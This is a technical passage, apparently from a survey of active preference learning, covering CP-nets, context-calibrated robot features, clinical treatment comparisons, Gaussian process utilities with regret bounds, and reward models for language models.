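This also limits what a CP-net can predict. If someone prefers having a balcony and prefers having a lift, the CP-net doesn't determine whether a flat with only the balcony is better than one with only the lift. It determines the best flat when every combination is available, but it may not determine the best one on a given list.

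Comparing options that differ in one attribute is enough to learn a CP-net. Koriche and Zanuttini proved that a learner can't learn efficiently if it may only show the person a complete CP-net and ask for a pair of options that the CP-net gets wrong. With both kinds of question, their method needs at most s + e log₂ n + e + 1 questions for n yes/no attributes, where s is the number of preferences listed in the CP-net and e is the number of arrows between attributes. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes.

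People can't easily check a complete CP-net, however. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, therefore use only comparisons that change one attribute. They assume that the arrows form no loops. If each preference depends on at most one other attribute, the method works as follows:

1. Ask about an attribute twice, first with all other attributes set to "no" and then with all of them set to "yes".
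2. If the two answers agree, the preference doesn't depend on anything else.
3. If they differ, change half of the other attributes back to "no" and ask again. The answer shows which half contains the attribute that matters. Keep halving until only one is left.

For n attributes and e arrows, this takes at most about 2n + e log₂ n comparisons, or about 122 for 20 attributes and 19 arrows. Any method that changes one attribute at a time needs at least 40 comparisons in the worst case.

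A preference may also depend on up to k other attributes. The method of Alanazi and colleagues then repeats each question in enough settings to cover every combination of values of any k attributes, which takes at most on the order of nk2^k log n comparisons. Their results also give two minimums, shown here for 20 yes/no attributes. The middle column follows from the counting argument used earlier, so it holds for yes/no questions of any kind.

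| Attributes a preference may depend on | Any yes/no questions | Comparisons that change one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 75 | 80 |
| 3 | 143 | 160 |
| 5 | 511 | 640 |
| 19 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,760 |

Each additional influence nearly doubles the minimum, but a learner that assumes there is only one can miss a preference that depends on two. Suppose someone prefers the suburb to the centre only if the flat has parking and isn't on a busy road. They choose the centre when every other attribute is set to "no", because there is no parking, and also when every other attribute is set to "yes", because the road is busy. The learner concludes that they always prefer the centre, and none of its questions about location reveals the mistake.

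The bounds above also assume error-free answers. Alanazi and colleagues adapt their single-influence method to handle a limited number of wrong or missing answers. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents an algorithm for inconsistent answers, along with complexity results.

### Calibrated features for a robot

CP-nets only show when a preference reverses, but often a feature's importance changes instead. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) study a robot arm that carries objects near a stove, a laptop and a person. They assume that circumstances such as the stove's heat change the importance of individual features, but not the person's priorities among broader aims, such as avoiding heat and protecting the laptop.

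The method first learns a calibrated feature, which adjusts an original feature for the circumstances. For the stove, a simple version would be 1 − h(1 − r), where h is the heat and r the distance, both between 0 and 1. This equals r when the stove is at full heat and 1 when the stove is off, so distance doesn't matter when it's off. If the calibrated feature has weight w in the utility, the weight on distance is wh. In place of this formula, the actual method trains a small neural network that takes in the original feature and a description of the whole scene, so nobody has to specify which circumstances matter.

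The learner trains each network with questions about a single feature. The person sees two scenes and says in which one the robot better respects, for example, the distance to the stove, or that the scenes are equal. The stove's temperature can differ between the scenes, so the person can compare a short distance from a warm stove with a longer distance from a hot one. If the temperature were always the same in both scenes, the answers would only show which distance is better at each temperature.

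In the second stage, the person answers ordinary questions about which scene they prefer overall. The learner only has to estimate one weight per calibrated feature.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people in three settings, each with three features, where the robot carries a block, a cup or a utensil. The alternatives were networks trained on overall preferences for between 1 and 50 other tasks. All methods received 100 preliminary answers if the circumstances affected one feature, and 300 if they affected all three. The methods then learned new tasks from a few overall preferences. The table shows how often they predicted the preferred scene in new pairs.

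| Setting and affected features | Calibrated, 5 questions | Best alternative, 5 questions | Calibrated, 10 questions | Best alternative, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The advantage ranged from 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points across the twelve combinations tested. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the alternatives needed ten times as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy.

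Calibrating the features takes many preliminary questions, so it reduces the total number of questions only if the person teaches the robot several tasks that reuse those features. If calibration takes 300 questions and reduces each new task from 100 questions to 10, the total is lower from the fourth task onward. This calculation assumes that heat affects the importance of distance in the same way in every task.

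When the stove was off, the learned feature still changed with distance, although it should have been constant. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this error to the learner picking its pairs at random, which missed important cases, and they suggest active learning as a remedy. They don't prove how many questions either stage needs.

Twelve people also taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from the stove. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature, then rated how well the learned features matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the original features and rose to 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Participants judged pictures of the learned features, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked the robot's behaviour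 in a full task.

The participants' preferences differed, which makes it harder to reduce the number of questions by learning from other people. For sharp utensils, six of the 12 only wanted more distance, while the others added details such as a minimum distance for every utensil. For the stove, one participant wanted the robot to stay outside a fixed circle regardless of the heat.

### Clinical comparisons for a stated type of patient

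Doctors also weigh outcomes differently for different patients. A drug for Parkinson's disease may reduce tremor but worsen memory, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile can depend on the patient's age. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) ask clinicians to compare two outcome profiles for a patient of a given sex, age group and disease duration. Each profile contains 13 scores for symptoms and side effects.

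For each patient, the learner estimates the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome of one drug to that of the other, rather than learning the whole utility function. If this probability is above 50%, the first drug is the better choice. Data on earlier patients give the likely outcomes under each drug, and the comparisons show how to value them. The learner chooses the question with the largest expected information gain about this probability, averaged over the patients to be treated.

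An example from Giordani and colleagues shows why this differs from learning as much as possible about the utility. Suppose a drug always improves mobility, but is equally likely to improve pain or make it worse by the same amount. If neither weight is known yet, asking whether pain relief is good would reveal a lot about the utility but nothing about which drug is better, because the effects on pain cancel out.

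Giordani and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated patients based on a real Parkinson's cohort. The simulated clinician's utility is linear in the 13 scores, but its weights depend on the patient's age and sex. One point of tremor counts about four times as much as one point of cognitive decline for the youngest patients, and this ratio is reversed for the oldest. In two of the three scenarios, one drug improves tremor by a fixed amount and worsens cognition by an amount that grows with age and time. In the third, the drugs have nearly identical effects.

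All methods used the same utility model and started with the same 20 random comparisons. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated probability after 80 comparisons, in percentage points.

| Rule for choosing questions | Nearly identical drugs | Moderate difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| Learn the utility as a whole | 3.6 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
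| Predict individual comparisons between the drugs' outcomes | 3.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Learn which drug is preferred | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

When the drugs differed moderately, the last two rules had nearly the same error after 150 comparisons, about 2 points. The targeted rule therefore mainly helps when clinicians have time to answer only a few dozen comparisons.

The three rules that choose their questions predicted the clinician's answers to new comparisons almost equally well. From 80 comparisons on, their accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points. Predicting answers is a separate goal from estimating a particular quantity.

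A single simulated clinician gave all the answers, with the kind of random error that the model assumes. Real clinicians may disagree with one another and may find it hard to compare two profiles of 13 scores. Giordani and colleagues prove a bound on the error from an approximation that makes the information gain quick to calculate, but they do not prove one on the number of questions needed.

### The cost of separate weights

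Two sexes and eight age groups give 16 types of patient, even if disease duration doesn't matter. Giving each type its own weights for 13 outcomes would require 208 weights. The bisection formula for error-free answers gives about 89 comparisons per type for an error of 0.01, or more than 1,400 in all. Each further yes/no circumstance would double the number of comparisons.

If each weight changes linearly with age and by a fixed amount with sex, each outcome has three numbers: a basic weight, the effect of age and the effect of sex. The resulting 39 numbers are weights on known features, such as tremor multiplied by age, so the same formula applies and gives about 314 comparisons. This estimate is rough because the features can't vary independently. The simulated clinician has only ten numbers for all patients.

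The model used by Giordani and colleagues allows nonlinear relationships and assumes that similar patients have similar utilities, so an answer about 70-year-olds also provides information about 75-year-olds. Calibrated features reduce the amount of data needed by sharing the effects of circumstances between tasks, and CP-nets do so by limiting the number of influences on each preference.

The shared structure can be wrong, as the two-feature model was in the leave and bonus example. A clinician might use one set of weights for patients up to age 75 and another for older patients. A learner that assumed the weights changed linearly with age, and asked only about the youngest and oldest patients, would not detect the error because its model would fit the answers perfectly.

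### When the pair determines which features matter

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model the behaviour in the example of the three flats. They assume that people compare two options only on the t features that differ most, and choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. The learner tries to recover the ranking that a person would give if they could consider all options at once, in which case they would use every feature.

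If the learner knows t, each choice still depends on a weighted sum of the differences in the selected features, which the learner also knows. But if people use only one feature, an error-free answer shows only whether more of that feature is good or bad. Choosing A over B because of the price shows that the person likes a low price, not how much price matters compared with size. The learner can infer the relative weights only from how consistently people choose, so binary search with error-free answers wouldn't work.

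Bower and Balzano prove a bound for pairs drawn at random. If d features stand out equally often and people use only one in each comparison, on the order of d² log(d/δ) comparisons are enough for a fixed error, provided the differences in the selected features are neither too small nor too large. A feature that rarely stands out requires many more comparisons, because most random pairs provide no information about its weight. An active learner could choose pairs in which that feature stands out, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

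They tested the model on judgments of how compact US legislative districts look, with 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs. In one set of three districts, people chose A over B 100% of the time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Seventeen of the 48 sets of three districts violated this rule, though some may have done so by chance. None contained a cycle in the majority choices, so in each set a single ranking agreed with the majority on every pair.

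The model nevertheless helped predict how people rank larger groups of districts. On six of seven test sets, its rankings agreed with people's rankings better than those of a standard Bradley-Terry model with the same features. On one set, the agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the Bradley-Terry model. On comparisons of shoes, the two models were about equally accurate.

Weights that depend on the pair don't always rule out a utility function. In the leave and bonus example, the utility difference between two offers equals

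(0.5 + 0.2 × average bonus) × difference in leave + (0.3 + 0.2 × average leave) × difference in bonus

so the weights seem to depend on the pair, although there is a single utility function. This works because each attribute affects the weight on the other equally. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) gives an example where the influence goes only one way: people care more about the wine selection when the restaurants on offer are expensive. One-way effects like this can produce cycles.

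A learner that assumes a utility function will fit one even when the person's choices don't follow any. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting a Bradley-Terry model in this case gives the closest match to the choice frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose the person in the flats example makes each of the three choices 80% of the time. If the learner queries all pairs equally often, it assigns every flat the same utility and predicts 50% for each choice. If it never queries A against C, it predicts that the person will choose A over C 94% of the time, although they actually choose C 80% of the time.

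Active learners are especially likely to make this mistake. After learning that A beats B and B beats C, Jamieson and Nowak's ranking algorithm would skip comparing A with C, the only comparison that could reveal the cycle.

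## Utilities modelled as Gaussian processes

Most of the methods so far require someone to know the form of the utility, such as its features or which attributes interact, but sometimes nobody does. For example, someone trying out a hearing aid can say which of two settings sounds better, but perhaps neither they nor the audiologist has a formula for how the sound depends on the settings. The learner can then make the weaker assumption that similar outcomes have similar utilities.

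### Similarity in place of features

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assigns a joint normal distribution to the utilities of any finite list of outcomes, with a mean for each outcome and a covariance for each pair. A function k(x, y), called the kernel, gives the covariances. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²))

where the length-scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance.

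Suppose the hearing aid has a treble setting from 0 to 10, and ℓ is 2. The utilities of settings 4 and 5 then have a correlation of 0.88, and those of settings 4 and 8 have a correlation of 0.14. Before the first question, the utility of every setting has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A Gaussian process utility still has the form w·φ(x), but with infinitely many features. With one attribute, the squared exponential kernel corresponds to the features e^(−x²/2ℓ²)(x/ℓ)^m/√(m!) for m = 0, 1, 2, …, with weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The features with large m are tiny unless x is much larger than ℓ, so a limited number of noisy answers can determine only the weights of the first few.

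### Updating the utilities after an answer

If people gave numerical ratings with normally distributed errors, the updated distribution would still be a Gaussian process, and simple formulas would give its mean and covariance. With comparisons, the learner observes only which option the person chose, so the exact updated distribution is not Gaussian and must be approximated. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable utilities given all the answers, then fits a normal distribution centred there whose log density has the same curvature at that point as that of the exact distribution.

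Rvzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, uses a faster method that processes one answer at a time. After each answer, it calculates the exact mean and covariance that the answer implies and replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian process that has the same two. In the hearing aid example, suppose the user compares settings 4 and 8 and prefers 4, and the random error in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formulas then give:

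| Setting | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.34 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The answer also changes the estimates for settings 2 and 10, which the user hasn't heard. Setting 6 is equally similar to both options, so the answer gives no information about it.

The next update treats this approximation as exact, so errors could build up. Rvzhov proves that the estimates still converge if the learner sometimes replaces its chosen pair with a closer pair on the line between the two options. Closer pairs keep the approximation error under control, though they reduce uncertainty more slowly than distant ones.

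### The information-gain rule

To choose a question, the learner calculates how much the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the whole function u. This reduction is the information gain, H(u) − H(u | q), where H(u) is the entropy of u in bits and H(u | q) is its expected entropy once the answer q is known. The gain is awkward to calculate directly because u has infinitely many values.

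A symmetry makes the calculation simple. The joint entropy of u and q is H(u) + H(q | u), and it is also H(q) + H(u | q). Setting these equal gives

H(u) − H(u | q) = H(q) − H(q | u)

The right-hand side only involves the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.29 bits when one has a 95% probability, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the entropy of the answer under the learner's current prediction. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew the utility function, because the person still makes random errors.

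The first question about the hearing aid could compare settings 4 and 4.1, or settings 2 and 8. In both comparisons, the learner gives each setting a 50% chance of being preferred, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. But the utilities of 4 and 4.1 typically differ by only 0.05, a tenth of the random error. Even someone who knew both utilities exactly could do little better than guess, so the answer provides only about 0.005 bits of information about them. The utilities of 2 and 8 typically differ by 1.4, so someone who knew them could usually predict the answer, which provides about 0.65 bits.

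These values come from an approximation like the one that Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use. If the learner's estimate of the utility difference is Δ with variance g, and the random error has variance v, the gain is about

h(Φ(Δ/√(v + g))) − √(c/(c + g)) · exp(−Δ²/(2(c + g)))

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and c is 1.09v. (The formula as Bıyık and colleagues print it has half this value of c, which overstates the gain.)

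The same formula shows when to ask a different question. Comparing settings 4 and 8 gives 0.63 bits the first time, but repeating the comparison would give only 0.32 bits, while comparing 0 with 6 would still give 0.65. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the information-gain rule also avoids comparing an option with itself, unlike an older rule that picks the question expected to remove the most volume from the version space.

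The rule picks the best single question, which isn't necessarily the best start to a series of questions. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson prove in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) that for linear utilities the best single question is also the best start, if the learner can construct its own options and the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how close the options are. They point out that the Gaussian process versions had no comparable guarantee.

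### From early methods to a robot that plays mini-golf

Chu and Ghahramani introduced Gaussian processes for learning from comparisons in 2005. According to *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (Yang and Klabjan, 2018), Brochu and colleagues extended the method to active learning in 2007. They aimed to find an item the person values highly in as few trials as possible, searching a continuous range of options rather than a fixed list.

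Bıyık and colleagues ran an early test of the information-gain rule with a robot arm. Ten people taught the arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each participant gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and could only vary the speed and angle of its shot. Participants watched pairs of shots and said which they preferred.

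Each participant answered 50 questions in mixed order. Three methods received 15 answers each: a Gaussian process with the information-gain rule, a Gaussian process with random questions, and a linear utility with its own information-gain rule. The other five questions tested the predictions. The robot then demonstrated the best shot according to each method, and the participants rated each shot from 1 to 9.

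| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear utility, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

With only 50 test answers in total, the difference in accuracy is 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are more convincing. They differ because a linear utility of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so the shot with the highest utility under the linear model went to a corner of the range even if the participant's favourite target was in the middle.

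The task therefore shows that a linear utility can fail badly, but not that a Gaussian process is necessary. A linear model that also included the squares and product of speed and angle would have five features and could peak in the middle, but the study didn't test one. The Gaussian process also used two features that the researchers had chosen. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to design the features, because the method becomes slow with many of them and couldn't work with the robot's full sequence of movements.

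In their simulations of driving and throwing, a linear model learned faster than the Gaussian process when the true utility was linear, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. When the true utility was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better.

Later work has extended or replaced most parts of this method. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) adds other kinds of answers, such as ratings in ordered categories and judgments of how much better one option is, and includes work on lower-body exoskeletons. Rvzhov's update avoids refitting the model to all the data after each answer. Newer rules are designed specifically for finding a single good option, and some have guarantees.

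### From regret to a number of questions

Most guarantees for Gaussian process methods bound the regret, which measures how much worse the options shown are than the best one. If the person would choose the best option over the first option shown 60% of the time and over the second 70% of the time, the regret of that question is the average excess over 50%, which is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. The total regret R(T) is the sum over T questions.

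The bounds depend on the maximum information gain of the kernel,

Γ(T) = ½ max log det(I + K/λ)

where K contains the covariances between the utility differences of T pairs, λ plays the role of the noise variance, and the maximum is over all choices of T pairs. This is the most that T noisy measurements could reveal about the function. For a linear utility with d attributes, Γ(T) is of order d log T, so Γ plays the part of the number of features. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, relate it to an effective dimension, in which a feature counts fully if its effect is large compared with the noise and hardly at all if it is small.

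If a method guarantees a total regret of order √(Γ(T)·T), its average regret per question is of order √(Γ(T)/T). An option drawn at random from those shown has at most this regret on average. Reducing this bound to ε requires T of order Γ(T)/ε².

For a squared exponential kernel, Γ(T) grows like a power of log T, so the number of questions T is of order 1/ε², apart from logarithms. The Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and with smoothness parameter ν their Γ(T) grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)). T^(2ν/(2ν+d)) is then of order 1/ε², so T is of order (1/ε)^(2+d/ν).

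### Eliminating options in rounds

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, give an algorithm that achieves this rate under the Bradley-Terry model. It divides the questions into rounds:

1. Choose the pair whose utility difference is most uncertain among the remaining options, and ask about it. Repeat until the round ends, without using any answers from this round to choose the pairs.
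2. Fit a utility function to the round's answers.
3. For each pair of remaining options, calculate an upper limit for the probability that the person prefers the first to the second. Discard any option for which this limit is below 50% against some other option.

With a budget of 10,000 questions, the five rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 questions. The learner can ignore the answers in step 1 because the uncertainty depends only on which pairs it has asked about. This independence also makes the limits in step 3 tighter by a factor of about √Γ than those in earlier proofs.

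Two methods from 2024 have weaker guarantees. Xu and colleagues compare the previous option with the most promising alternative, and Pásztor and colleagues choose the two options as moves in a game. The table shows what the bounds mean for two attributes and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5.

| Method | Regret bound, without logarithms | Increase in questions when the error halves |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 268 million times |
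| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²Γ√T | 25 times |
| Kayal and colleagues | √(ΓT) | 7 times |

With three attributes, the first bound grows faster than T, so it no longer guarantees any progress. The same is true of the second bound with five attributes. Kayal and colleagues' bound always grows more slowly than T.

The constant κ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve becomes for very unequal pairs. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000, so κ² is nearly 500 million. Kayal and colleagues remove κ from their bound by showing that, after the first round, each remaining option beats any other between 25% and 75% of the time, a range in which the curve is steep.

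But the bound only applies after at least T₀ questions, and T₀ still depends on κ. Under the condition in the paper's appendix, T₀ grows at least as fast as κ⁴. For utilities from −5 to 5, T₀ is more than 10¹⁹. If utilities only range from 0 to 1, κ is about 5 and this restriction disappears, but the constants in the bound are still large. With 100 options, λ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on average regret drops below the worst possible regret only after more than 100,000 × Γ questions.

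Simulations are more encouraging. Kayal and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial functions and on 20 Yelp users' ratings of 275 restaurants. Each restaurant was described by 32 numbers computed from the text of its reviews. The algorithm had lower average regret than the method of Pásztor and colleagues in every test. Its regret was high at first and dropped sharply at the end of each round.

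Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both options in one step by maximising the sum of the two estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference. In the kernel case, the main term of their bound is of order Γ√T, which is weaker than the bound of Kayal and colleagues, but κ appears only in a term that hardly grows with T for very smooth kernels. The two methods had similar regret in their simulation with a Matérn kernel. That simulation had 30 options and 2,000 questions, enough to ask about each of the 435 possible pairs more than four times, so it is little evidence of how the methods compare in very short interviews.

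### Comparisons and numerical ratings

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of questions needed is of the same order for comparisons as for numerical ratings. For Matérn kernels, Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that any method using ratings needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) ratings, which matches the number of comparisons above up to logarithmic factors.

A lower bound for ratings also limits what comparisons can achieve. Two noisy ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. A method that needs N comparisons can therefore run on 2N ratings, so using comparisons can reduce the number of questions by at most half. Kayal and colleagues call this argument informal in their case, because the lower bound assumes normally distributed errors and the Bradley-Terry model implies a different distribution. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*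 (2026) makes the argument exact for a model in which the choice probability rises linearly with the utility difference.

Ma and Scarlett extend the lower bound for ratings to any continuous kernel that isn't constant, showing that no method can guarantee a regret below the order of √(ΓT/log T). The rate √(ΓT) is therefore close to the best possible for many kernels besides the two discussed here.

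A comparison can be less informative than a rating even when the order is the same. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison between equally good options gives three quarters as much information about the utility difference as the difference between two equally noisy ratings does. If the person chooses one option 99% of the time, this falls to 3%. Discarding bad options early therefore matters more with comparisons than with ratings.

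The guarantee for Rvzhov's faster method has a larger gap between comparisons and ratings. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5d, reducing the error tenfold takes 464 times as many ratings with the best known methods, but 10,000 times as many comparisons with this one. Rvzhov leaves open whether the gap can be narrowed. It isn't inherent to using comparisons, since Kayal and colleagues match the rate for ratings by refitting the utility at the end of each round.

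### More attributes

Assuming that similar outcomes have similar utilities helps less as the number of attributes grows, because most outcomes are then far from any the person has compared. The middle column of the table gives the order of Γ after 10,000 questions for the squared exponential kernel, ignoring constants. It uses the formula in Ma and Scarlett, (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d. The last column gives the order for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5.

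| Attributes | Γ for the squared exponential kernel | Increase in questions when the error halves, Matérn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 5 times |
| 2 | 158 | 7 times |
| 5 | 11,000 | 16 times |
| 10 | 14 million | 64 times |

The squared exponential kernel is usually said to need 1/ε² questions, ignoring the logarithmic factor shown in the middle column. With five or more attributes and 10,000 questions, that factor is larger than the number of questions, so the formula no longer describes what those questions can achieve.

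Learning a utility assumed to be smooth still takes far fewer answers than learning one assumed only to be monotone, which takes on the order of (1/ε)^d answers even without noise. For the Matérn kernel, the exponent grows by 0.4 per attribute instead of 1. A short list of correct features reduces the number of answers far more, because the exponent then doesn't grow with the number of attributes.

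*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adapts local search methods to pairwise comparisons in problems with many attributes. Searching near a good option needs fewer questions than covering the whole space, but it can miss a better option elsewhere.

### Finding the best option or learning the whole utility

The regret bounds apply to finding the best option. After Kayal and colleagues' algorithm discards treble settings 7 to 10, it no longer includes them in comparisons, so it may not learn whether 8 is better than 10. This matters only if the utility will later be used to rank new options, as in the transplant study, or if the best setting becomes unavailable.

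*Action*, a chapter of Stanford's course on learning from preferences, distinguishes these goals as reducing uncertainty and managing it. The information-gain rule reduces uncertainty about the whole function, so it may select two poor options simply because it is unclear which is worse. Such a question adds to total regret, which makes sense if the person has to walk in a badly adjusted exoskeleton to answer it, but less so if they only look at two pictures.

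The knowledge gradient is a rule for choosing questions solely to improve the final choice. It selects the question whose answer is expected to raise the estimated utility of the best option the most. A question about two options that are both clearly worse than the current favourite therefore has little value, however uncertain its answer. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, show how to calculate the knowledge gradient exactly for comparisons, which researchers had considered intractable. The rule often did better than existing rules on benchmark problems, although they also describe a case where it does poorly.

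Rvzhov proves convergence rates for both the error in the estimated utility and the loss from the final choice. The theory is less complete when people compare whole sequences of actions. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) proves that the average regret goes to zero in that setting, but leaves the best possible rate open. The known method for achieving that rate divides the space of options into small regions, which requires feedback on individual steps.

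### When the kernel is wrong

All these bounds assume that the learner uses the right kernel. Suppose the hearing aid user's utility has a length-scale of 0.5, because the device whistles at certain treble settings, but the learner uses 2. Given the utilities of settings 4 and 6, the learner calculates a standard deviation of 0.17 for setting 5, whereas the correct length-scale would give 0.98. It therefore has little reason to ask about setting 5, although that could be the best setting or the worst.

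The answers don't necessarily correct this overconfidence. In Kayal and colleagues' method, the uncertainty depends only on which pairs were asked about, so surprising answers don't increase it, and the algorithm can discard the best option and never return to it. In Rvzhov's update, no answer ever increases the uncertainty, and surprising answers reduce it the most. An answer that the learner gave a 2% chance reduces the variance more than eight times as much as the opposite answer would have. This is correct if the kernel is right, because a surprising answer then reveals a lot about the utilities, but if the kernel is wrong, the learner should have treated the surprise as a sign of a problem.

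A similar problem affects Thompson sampling, a popular rule that draws one plausible utility function at random and shows the option with the highest utility under it. Stanford warns that an overconfident learner using this rule stops exploring too early, while an underconfident one wastes questions on poor options.

Kayal and colleagues call their assumption about the utility very general because common kernels allow functions that can approximate almost any continuous function. But their bound also requires the utility's variation, as measured by the kernel, to be at most B, and the confidence limits widen as B grows. The squared exponential kernel only allows extremely smooth functions, so closely approximating a utility that drops abruptly at a threshold, such as the volume at which sound becomes painful, requires a very large B.

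Rvzhov describes a general trade-off in which smoother kernels allow faster learning but can represent fewer functions. When in doubt, a rougher Matérn kernel is the safer choice, because it also allows the functions that a smoother one does, though possibly with a larger B. However, it requires more questions. With five attributes, halving the error takes 16 times as many questions when ν is 2.5 and 40 times as many when ν is 1.5. Learners can also estimate the length-scale from the answers, but the guarantees for a known kernel don't cover this step, and a few dozen comparisons may not be enough to tell a smooth utility from one with a narrow peak between the options tried.

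## Reward models for language models and other general function classes

A Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and there is no obvious one for text. Developers of language models therefore use a neural network that learns its own features. This network, called a reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people will like the answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

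### Fitting the reward to comparisons

A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, usually under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the two answers currently have rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, and the labeller picks the second. The model gave that choice a probability of 38%, so training raises the second reward and lowers the first, with a gradient proportional to the remaining 62%. If the model had given the choice a probability of 99%, the gradient would have been 62 times smaller and the label would have changed the model very little.

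Such labels still cost money, especially when the labellers need medical or other expert training. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues note in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

### Pairs whose order is still in doubt

*Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) starts with a fixed pool of answer pairs. For each pair, a vector z of d numbers describes how the two answers differ, and the reward difference is w·z for some unknown weights w. The learner must identify the better answer in every pair, with failure probability at most δ, but doesn't have to find the weights accurately.

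Many earlier methods select the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Suppose the learner has narrowed one pair's difference to between 1 and 5, and another's to between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, but it is entirely positive, so it is already clear which answer in that pair is better. The learner should therefore query the second pair.

Zhao and Jun turn this idea into an objective. Let λ_z be the share of labels that go to pair z, and p_z the probability that a labeller prefers its first answer. The matrix H(λ) = Σ λ_z p_z(1 − p_z) zzᵀ is the average Fisher information per label. The best shares are those that achieve

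ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (w·z)²

The numerator is the variance of the estimated reward difference, multiplied by the number of labels. Dividing by the squared difference gives priority to pairs that are close to a tie.

Suppose the pool has two pairs that depend on separate features, with reward differences of 1 and 0.1. The number of labels needed for a pair with difference g is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)g²), which is 5 for the first pair and 401 for the second. ρ* is the sum of these values, 406, and 99% of the labels go to the second pair.

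The learner doesn't know w, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that roughly estimates it. In each later round, it calculates the best shares from the current estimate, collects labels and refits the weights. It then drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, which halves each round. When no pairs are left, the algorithm asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final weights to the new answers, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the answers didn't influence the choice of questions.

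Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of order ρ* + d²/κ, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool. The bound depends on the instance because ρ* is small when the pool contains few near-ties. Zhao and Jun describe it as the first such bound for this problem.

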